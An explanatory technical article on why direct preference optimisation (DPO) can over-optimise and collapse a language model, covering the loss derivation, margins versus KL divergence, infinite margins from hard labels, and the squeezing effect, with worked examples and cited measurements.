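# Over-optimisation collapse in direct preference optimisation (DPO)

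## What DPO trains and what the margin measures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that needs less computation. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't generate answers during training. Developers have used DPO or a variant to train many openly released chat models, including Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3 and Llama 3 Instruct (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

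DPO can also ruin a model through over-optimisation, in which, past a certain point, the model's answers get worse while the quantity being optimised keeps improving. In severe cases, called collapse, the text becomes repetitive, off-topic or incoherent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a decline in quality over several passes through UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. The win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline answer) rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply.

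Training loss and accuracy can fail to reveal collapse because they are measured on fixed text, while collapse is a fault in the text the model generates. At every step, the software computes the probability that the model assigns to the two answers in each pair. It uses these probabilities to calculate the loss and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then compared each run's loss and accuracy with its win rate as judged by GPT-4. They found little or no correlation for DPO.

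### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To turn such labels into something a computer can fit, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the judge's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

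P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

The other ingredient is the objective of RLHF. Write π for the policy, the language model in training, and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it (SFT: training a model to imitate given answers). RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

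average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy generates more text that the reference model would rarely produce. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.72) in the probability ratio. β is the amount of reward needed to offset each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain in the original DPO paper that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

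This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under the same average, r − β log(π/π_ref), and divide by −β. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising the average of log( π / (π_ref · e^(r/β)) ). Apart from a constant that makes the denominator sum to one, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and a reweighted version of the reference. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the reweighted reference:

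π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Solving for the reward instead gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses of a pair and drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference, which leaves an expression in two language models and nothing else. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π_opt and minimises the negative log-probability of the labels, averaged over all pairs:

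loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Lambert shows that the DPO loss can be computed in a few lines of code, which sum each response's token log-probabilities under the policy and reference models, subtract, multiply by β and apply the log-sigmoid.

The algebra is exact, but it describes the policy that a perfect fit would produce. The KL penalty entered the derivation through π_opt, but only β remains of it in the loss, which has no term that measures KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL constraint therefore holds at the optimum but not during training, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses to explain why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that reaching that optimum would require the policy's log-probabilities to reproduce the true reward for every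 prompt and every possible response. But fitting a dataset gives accuracy only on responses like those in it.

In DPO, β fixes the KL distance of the ideal solution, so Lambert describes the distance as static, with training stepping straight to that solution. In practice, the length of the run matters too. In the 2024 summarisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues, the KL divergence kept rising through a single pass over the data while β stayed constant.

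### Log-ratio, implicit reward and margin

The log-ratio of a response is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), in nats. It normally starts at zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. A value of −2 means the response has become about 7.4 times less probable. Multiplying the log-ratio by β gives the implicit reward, which replaces the reward model's score used in RLHF. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the log-ratio gap is the margin divided by β. The loss on a pair depends only on the margin. It is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 0.0067 at a margin of 5.

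In these definitions β converts log-ratios to units of reward, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. Two models trained with different β can therefore have identical margin curves but have changed by very different amounts. A margin of 5 means a modelled preference probability of 0.993 whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, that margin requires a gap of 50 nats, so the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has changed by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. At β = 0.5, it requires only 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

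The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes, so a loss of 50 nats can be a small change per token if the response is long. A rejected response of 250 tokens loses 50 nats if each token becomes about 18 per cent less probable. Spread evenly over a response of only ten tokens, the same loss is 5 nats per token, which leaves each token with less than one per cent of its former probability.

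The same margin can also result from different changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. A gap of 50 nats can come from the chosen response rising by 25 and the rejected one falling by 25, or from the chosen response falling by 10 and the rejected one falling by 60, and the loss is the same in both cases. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes, DPO optimises a relative margin and does not directly constrain absolute probabilities or how probability spreads over other outputs. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert points to a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, as a case where the margin widens while the chosen response's log-probability can drift down. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

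A positive margin also does not mean that the policy makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that where the reference prefers the rejected response, DPO has to overcome those odds first. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 100 times more probable than the chosen one. A gap of 3 nats cuts that ratio to about 5. The margin is positive and an accuracy based on implicit rewards counts the pair as correct, but the model would still write the rejected response about five times as often.

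### Why a large margin need not mean a large divergence

The margin and the KL divergence are both calculated from log-ratios, which is probably why people treat one as a stand-in for the other. But the KL divergence averages them over responses the policy generates now (on-policy responses), so measuring it requires sampling from the model. The margin uses the fixed pairs in the dataset, which often come from other models or from people (off-policy data).

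Forward KL is the average of log( π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ) over responses sampled from the reference. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that forward KL penalises a policy for giving low probability to text that the reference favours, while KL in the usual direction penalises it for giving high probability to text that the reference finds improbable. The usual KL is therefore more informative about collapse. Suppose that one answer in ten has become a junk response that the reference would have written one time in a million, and the other answers keep their old relative proportions. The usual KL is then about 1.06 nats and the forward KL about 0.11.

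Suppose the reference assigns a rejected response a probability of one in a million, and training lowers its log-probability by 50 nats while all other responses keep their relative shares. The margin grows by 50β, or 5 at β = 0.1. But the policy has moved only about one millionth of its probability, spread across the other responses. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore about 0.000001 nats, and a reader could not tell the two models' outputs apart.

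A model that almost always produces nonsense can have the same margin. In a hypothetical second run with the same reference, a single nonsensical response, also one in a million under the reference, now has almost all of the probability. Every other response has fallen by 10 nats in log-probability, except the rejected one, which has fallen by 60. At β = 0.1, the two runs compare as follows.

| | Harmless run | Wrecked run |
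|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen response (nats) | 0.000001 | −10 |
| Log-ratio of rejected response (nats) | −50 | −60 |
| Log-ratio gap (nats) | 50 | 50 |
| Margin | 5 | 5 |
| Loss on the pair | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.00005 | 10 |

A large margin is therefore a reason to measure the divergence, but it does not prove that the divergence is large. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) observes that a small KL divergence also does not prevent the log-ratios of a particular pair from being in the wrong order, because it limits only the distance between the two distributions as a whole.

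One row of the table, the chosen response's log-ratio, does give some warning. It is close to zero in the harmless run and strongly negative in the wrecked one. When the reference model comes from SFT on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use this in the 2024 paper to show that the average chosen log-ratio approximates the forward KL with its sign reversed. A falling chosen log-ratio is therefore a rough measure of divergence, though forward KL is not very sensitive to junk that the model produces only occasionally. A fall can also accompany improvement, since in their experiments win rates first rose as the chosen log-ratio fell and dropped only after it passed a threshold.

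The wrecked run is an invented case, but a proof supports its logic. Song and colleagues consider three possible responses and a reference policy that assigns probability to only two of them. They construct a policy whose implicit rewards are arbitrarily accurate on those two responses, but whose KL divergence from the reference is infinite because it puts some probability on the third. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so real divergences stay finite. They can still be very large, because a response that the reference almost never generates has a very large log-ratio once the policy starts to generate it.

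In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured half the average squared log-ratio gap on the dataset and the KL divergence on the model's own samples during training on a summarisation task. Close to the reference, the two rose together but on different scales. In runs with a squared loss in place of DPO's logistic one, the first went from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 30 nats. With a small β, the gap grew quickly and the relationship became hard to see. The preference pairs therefore give a usable hint of the KL divergence early in a run but a poor one later, when the risk of collapse is greater.

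Ordinary runs produce large divergences. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one pass over the same kind of Reddit summaries and measured the KL divergence of the finished policies from the reference. It averaged 45 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. That is roughly one nat per token, which on average makes each token the policy writes two to four times as probable as it was under the reference.

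## Why the loss lets the margin grow without limit

The DPO loss has no target value for the margin. Whatever the margin on a pair is, a larger one gives a lower loss. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, shows how this plays out. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive it in the original DPO paper as

gradient = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

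Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The weight σ(−margin) sets the strength of this push, and falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.119 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The push weakens but never reverses, because the weight is positive at every finite margin.

If each step raised the margin by an amount proportional to the weight, the margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. This slowdown is useful, since Rafailov and colleagues found that an update without the weight can make the language model degenerate. But common optimisers partly undo it. RMSProp, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their 2024 experiments, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the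 weights of all pairs shrink together, the division cancels much of the shrinkage.

Because a positive margin does not guarantee a correct ranking, the weight can also shrink too soon. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1 and a reference that puts the chosen response 3 nats below the rejected one. Once training has narrowed the deficit to 1 nat, the margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the policy still prefers the rejected response. On UltraFeedback, about 45 per cent of pairs started with a deficit even when the reference had already been trained on preferences. DPO therefore pushes less on some pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, while it keeps pushing, however weakly, on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

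### Hard labels and the infinite margin

Only a pull in the other direction can stop a margin from growing, and in the DPO loss that pull comes from disagreement between labels. Let p be the share of raters who prefer y⁺ to y⁻, and let m be the margin. The average loss on the pair is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The second term grows with m, and the two terms balance where σ(m) = p, which gives m = log( p / (1 − p) ). The best margin is 1.39 if 80 per cent of raters prefer y⁺, and 4.6 if 99 per cent do. If all of them do, the second term vanishes and no finite margin is best. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that the best predictor is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain.

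Preference datasets often record a single winner for each pair. The best-known criticism of DPO, made in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), starts from this fact. Even if the true preference for one response is 0.8, a single label gives an observed preference of 1 for whichever response won. Three independent raters would still be unanimous 52 per cent of the time. The best fit to unanimous labels is an infinite margin, which means the rejected response has zero probability.

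β cannot prevent this. A larger β reduces the log-ratio gap needed to reach a finite margin, but an infinite margin requires an infinite gap at any β. In terms of the RLHF objective, the implied reward difference is infinite, so no finite penalty on divergence can outweigh it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on a problem with three possible responses a, b and c, where the data held one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 training steps DPO had put essentially all the probability on a, at every strength of regularisation they tried.

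Even an infinite margin can occur with a small KL divergence from the reference. If the reference makes two responses equally likely and every label favours the first, DPO's optimum is to write the first every time, at a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. This optimum is the same for β = 0.01 and β = 100, so β fails to control the divergence as it should. In a language model, the divergence can be far larger. If the reference gives a chosen response a log-probability of −50, a policy that always writes that response has a divergence of 50 nats.

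RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its scores stay finite. A perfect fit would make them infinite. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats.

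Song and colleagues bound how far the RLHF optimum can be from the reference policy. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero. The optimum's penalty, β times the KL divergence, therefore cannot exceed its gain in average reward, which is at most 2R. This limits the divergence to 2R/β. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, that is a loose limit of 100 nats. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio and has no such bound.

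### Responses outside the data

Growth in the margin does harm only if probability ends up on bad text. The DPO loss does not measure this because it is computed only on the responses in the dataset. The probability of a response that appears in no pair can rise from one in a million to one in two without directly affecting the loss. RLHF, by contrast, samples from the policy during training, so a response that the policy has begun to produce often will appear in the samples and incur the KL penalty.

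Whether this matters depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that the trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a limit C on the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) that holds for every response and every policy under consideration. They prove that with global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, as they show with a three-response example in which the KL divergence is infinite. RLHF needs only local coverage, a limit on the ratio for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that divergence.

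Global coverage is impossible for a language model if the policy can be anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 strings of 53 tokens, the maximum length of the summaries in Song and colleagues' experiments. The reference must give some of these strings a probability below one in 10^249, and C would have to exceed 10^249 to cover a policy that always wrote one of them. Fine-tuning won't reach most such policies, so the C needed in practice is smaller. But nobody can compute how much smaller, and the theorem doesn't give a usable guarantee for an actual run.

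Song and colleagues also tested whether the missing term matters in practice by adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss and repeating their one-pass summarisation runs. The penalty reduced the final divergence from 69 to 49 nats for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 45 to 27 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and win rates rose. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary DPO lets the policy drift further than it would under the objective from which DPO is derived.

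*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that even a KL penalty that works as intended is too weak. Its coverage coefficient is the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the earlier example, one time in ten, the policy writes a junk response that the reference writes one time in a million. The KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, against 1 for the reference itself. Preference data sampled from the reference would almost never include the junk response, so its estimated reward is close to a guess, and the KL penalty for relying on that guess is small.

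Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation is unavoidable when data are incomplete or whether existing algorithms use the data badly. Theory from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed record of past choices, supports the second explanation. Pessimistic algorithms give lower ratings to options with little data, and the amount of data they need depends on how well the data cover one good policy. For algorithms without pessimism, it depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. Earlier work placed both DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, in this second group for a simplified linear model. Huang and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Song and colleagues view KL more favourably, but they also acknowledge that a probability ratio can be exponentially large even when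 the KL divergence is bounded.

### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) express the same gap in linear algebra. Their matrix Q has a column for every possible combination of prompt and response, and a row for each preference pair. Each row has +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Q by the vector of log-ratios gives the log-ratio gap of every pair, and the DPO loss depends on the policy only through those gaps.

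Their summarisation dataset has 92,000 pairs, so Q has 92,000 rows and vastly more columns. Such a matrix has a large null space, meaning that many changes to the log-ratios leave every gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Proposition 1 in the paper gives two conditions under which probability can move to responses outside the dataset. The first is that some change in the null space affects only responses in the dataset. The second is that every prompt has at least one possible response outside it, which is always true in practice. Under these conditions the loss has infinitely many minima that place weight on responses outside the dataset.

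The proof starts from any minimum of the loss. It lowers the log-probabilities of some responses in the data by a vector in the null space of Q, which leaves every gap unchanged. The probabilities then add up to less than one. The proof assigns the missing probability to responses outside the data, which appear in no row of Q, so the loss stays the same.

The smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. The loss is lowest when y₁ and y₂ have equal log-ratios. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieves this, but so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and, as a limiting case, (0, 0, 1). Neither label includes y₃, so the loss is the same whether the policy never produces y₃ or always does.

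A single ordinary preference pair is enough to satisfy the null-space condition, since lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by 10 nats leaves the gap between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one to satisfy and offer contradictory labels as a way to satisfy it. Contradictory labels matter because they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. When all labels agree, the loss has no such minimum, but for every policy on the way to an infinite margin, there are still infinitely many others with the same training loss and more probability outside the data.

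Limiting the margin would not determine how much probability each response gets. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this for IPO, their alternative to DPO, which targets a fixed margin. If the data cover only two of three responses, any policy with the right ratio between those two is optimal, whatever probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general point that controlling the ratio within a pair does not keep each response's probability near its reference value. In the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, IPO still over-optimised, though less than DPO.

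To test whether training finds such solutions, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. Each output is a path through a tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate three of the sequences, then applied DPO with a single preference pair made from two of them. Substantial probability moved to sequences that appeared in neither stage of training, mostly to a few of them. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

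DPO results varied between runs with the same settings. In one run at β = 0.1, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, while repeats distributed the probability differently. This would be expected if the loss does not fully determine where the probability goes and chance plays a part. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data and uses meaningless sequences, so it cannot show that the unseen sequences are bad or how often a real language model would fail this way. In real models, where the probability goes is less arbitrary, partly because of the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to the output that is already most likely.

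### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The original paper presents DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two share an optimal policy whenever the logistic loss has a finite minimiser, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When each pair has a single hard label, the loss typically has no finite minimiser. The proof also concerns exact optima, so it does not apply to the intermediate policies that training produces.

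*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* adds a condition on the reference model. In the RLHF optimum, the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. The optimum therefore prefers the chosen response only if

log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) > −( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) / β

For a pair on which 80 per cent of raters agree, the reward difference is 1.39. At β = 0.1, the condition holds unless the reference model makes the rejected response more than about a million times as likely as the chosen one. At β = 0.5, it fails once that ratio exceeds 16. A larger β, which developers choose for safety, therefore makes this failure more likely. Long responses also make it more likely, because their log-probabilities can easily differ by tens of nats.

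The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the condition fails. RLHF settles at a fixed compromise between reward and divergence, while DPO keeps optimising for an advantage over the reference and can stall, as its gradient fades, at a policy that still prefers the rejected response. The description of the stall is convincing and matches the example from Yuan and colleagues. The claim that the objectives differ is weaker, because the algebra that derives DPO from RLHF holds whichever response the optimum prefers, and the paper notes that the RLHF optimum also prefers the rejected response in these cases. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks a pair the way people do. The two methods differ because DPO's loss has no finite optimum and its data lack coverage.

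Wills and colleagues examine what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The model gives each response a score, so the log-odds of preferences must add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C. About 94 per cent must then prefer A to C. If the real figure is 80 per cent, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent. A larger language model does not help. Wills and colleagues also prove that a loss close to the best achievable by any predictor guarantees near-optimal accuracy at predicting preferences. But accuracy here means only that the margin has the right sign, and they note that this can happen while both responses lose probability. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the quality of generated text.

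### What limits the growth in practice

The optimal margin is infinite only in an idealised setting where all three conditions hold: the labels are hard, the policy can fit each pair separately, and training is unlimited. With several raters per pair, or soft labels that record a preference of 0.8 as 0.8, the optimal margin is finite and β again controls how far the policy moves. If the data also cover the possible responses and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, DPO's optimum is the RLHF optimum for the true reward, as the original derivation intends.

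Real runs are also short. A pass through 92,000 pairs at the batch size Rafailov and colleagues used in 2024 takes about 720 steps, and each pair contributes to just one of them. That is too little training for any pair's margin to approach infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting they describe. In the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, the machine learning researcher Cho suspects that DPO owes its success more to luck, randomness and tuning, including early stopping, than to its derivation. This is a conjecture, and its supporting analysis uses a simplified loss that starts at zero, whereas DPO's real loss starts at 0.69 with a weight of 0.5 on every pair.

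Even short runs can over-optimise. In the 2024 experiments, runs with a small β reached their best win rate after about a quarter of a pass through the data, after which it declined. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated fitting of the same pairs cannot explain the decline. The infinite-margin argument explains why nothing in the loss stops the margin from growing, but the decline begins long before margins become extreme.

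Because a language model uses the same parameters for every response, it cannot set each margin independently. Two similar pairs with opposite labels push the parameters in opposite directions, as two raters who disagree about one pair would, and this can keep margins finite even with hard labels. Sharing parameters also determines what happens to responses outside the data, which can help or harm. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with preference data on only 50 of them and the best response among the other 50. DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses in the data but raised that of the best response. They then removed the shared features and used 500 responses, half of them outside the data. The probability of the unseen responses rose again, but DPO had no information about which of them were good and could favour poor ones over the best.

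## Where the probability goes when rejected answers are pushed down

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely. The loss does not specify which ones. That depends largely on the function that turns the language model's internal scores into probabilities, and on how similarly the model represents the two answers.

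### One step through the softmax

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Token i gets probability p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_i is its logit.

Suppose training takes a gradient step of size s on the logits to lower the log-probability of a rejected token y. The logit of y falls by s(1 − p_y), and the logit of every other token i rises by s·p_i, where p_i is the token's probability before the step. Tokens that are already likely therefore get a larger boost. The example below shows the result with four tokens and a step of size 1 against the least likely one.

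| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The step lowered D's probability by less than 0.01, but A's rose by 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from B and C, which the step did not target. B and C lost probability even though their logits rose, because A's logit rose much more and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

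For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains probability only if its own probability exceeds Σ p_j² − p_y. In the example, this threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, and only A is above it. The sum of squares is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability, so a peaked distribution has a high threshold.

The threshold is lower when the rejected token is more probable. If training pushes down A instead of D, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. A step of size 1 then gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. Pushing down something the model often writes spreads probability out, while pushing down something it almost never writes concentrates it. Off-policy rejected answers are more often unlikely under the model, because the model did not write them.

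Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single softmax whose inputs stay fixed, pushing down one output lowers its probability and raises the probability of the most likely other output. They also prove that if the distribution is uniform, all the other outputs gain equally.

They describe the rest as trends, supported by approximate arguments and simulations. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected output is less likely. In their summary, they list it as guaranteed that the lost probability goes largely to the most likely output, but they prove only that this output gains probability.

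In one simulation, a classifier with 50 classes put most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. A push of the same size against class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is often larger than 50,000.

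This analysis leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer, which can cancel the effect. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the terms that depend on probability drop out. The chosen token's logit rises by s, the rejected token's falls by s, and the others don't change. With B as the chosen token and D as the rejected one, the probabilities in the example end at 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003, so A loses probability. But two answers to one prompt share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing still dominates where the preceding texts are dissimilar, but leave the exact interaction to future work.

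### From single tokens to repeated phrases

Two more steps of the same size against D would raise A's probability to 0.949. The push on D's logit doesn't weaken as D's probability approaches zero, because the factor 1 − p_y approaches one. The process slows only because the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows. Steps in real training are far smaller, but there are many of them, and they act on thousands of positions that share the same parameters.

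The effect compounds over a sequence of generated tokens. Suppose a model has just written a ten-token phrase, and at each of the next ten positions the most likely token is the one that would repeat the phrase, with a probability of 0.70. The chance of a complete repeat is 0.70 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If squeezing raises each probability to 0.803, the chance is 11 per cent, and at 0.949 it is 59 per cent. Squeezing can therefore make repetition much more common just by raising its probability where it was already the most likely continuation.

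The entropy of such a model's predictions falls, and sampling from it increasingly resembles greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains the repeated phrases that Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. They also point out that the tokens the model is most confident in need not form a good answer, since those tokens reflect whatever bias the model had before DPO.

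Squeezing can also occur outside DPO. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent and extends the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

### Measurements in language models

To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of rated conversations, or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

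During DPO, the log-likelihoods of all these responses fell. They fell faster for rejected answers than for their paraphrases, and faster for paraphrases of rejected answers than for paraphrases of chosen ones. We would expect this pattern if changing the likelihood of one answer moves the likelihood of similar text in the same direction. But that effect alone does not easily explain why the likelihood of unrelated text also fell so quickly.

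Ren and Sutherland found that the probability moved to the greedy response, which takes the most likely token at each step. Its log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data in DPO, while that of the chosen answers rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. If the answers averaged 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

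The greedy response in this measurement is the series of top choices the model made when given, at each position, the preceding tokens of the chosen answer. The researchers recorded the probability of each top choice. The rise in these probabilities shows that predictions became sharper along chosen answers, but it doesn't show what the model would write when continuing from its own words.

The tracked answers also had too little probability to account for the greedy response's gain, since a log-likelihood of −130 corresponds to a probability below 10^−56. That gain must have come mainly from other text that the model used to produce, just as token A's gain came mainly from B and C.

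Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and found that log-likelihoods fell faster during DPO after ten epochs than after one. They suggest this happens because more fine-tuning leaves the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, the two conditions that strengthen squeezing.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated this kind of measurement in 2026 on Pythia-410M with about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. Standard DPO changed the average log-likelihoods as follows.

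| Quantity | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio gap | +14.45 |
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 |
| Greedy response | +5.85 |

The paper calls the first quantity the margin, but does not multiply it by β as the DPO loss does. At the paper's β of 0.1, the margin in the DPO loss is only about 1.4, which corresponds to a modelled preference probability of 0.81. Probabilities can therefore shift a lot even when this margin is modest. Unrelated responses fell slightly more than the rejected ones, although no training pair marked them as rejected. Some were scrambled words, whose loss does no harm, but others were ordinary English.

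The size of the effect varies greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, the same paper found that the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 nats for LLaMA-7B. In another set of Pythia-410M runs with the same number of pairs and passes, it fell by 4.84 nats under standard DPO instead of 11.90, so the direction of the Pythia result is more reliable than its exact size.

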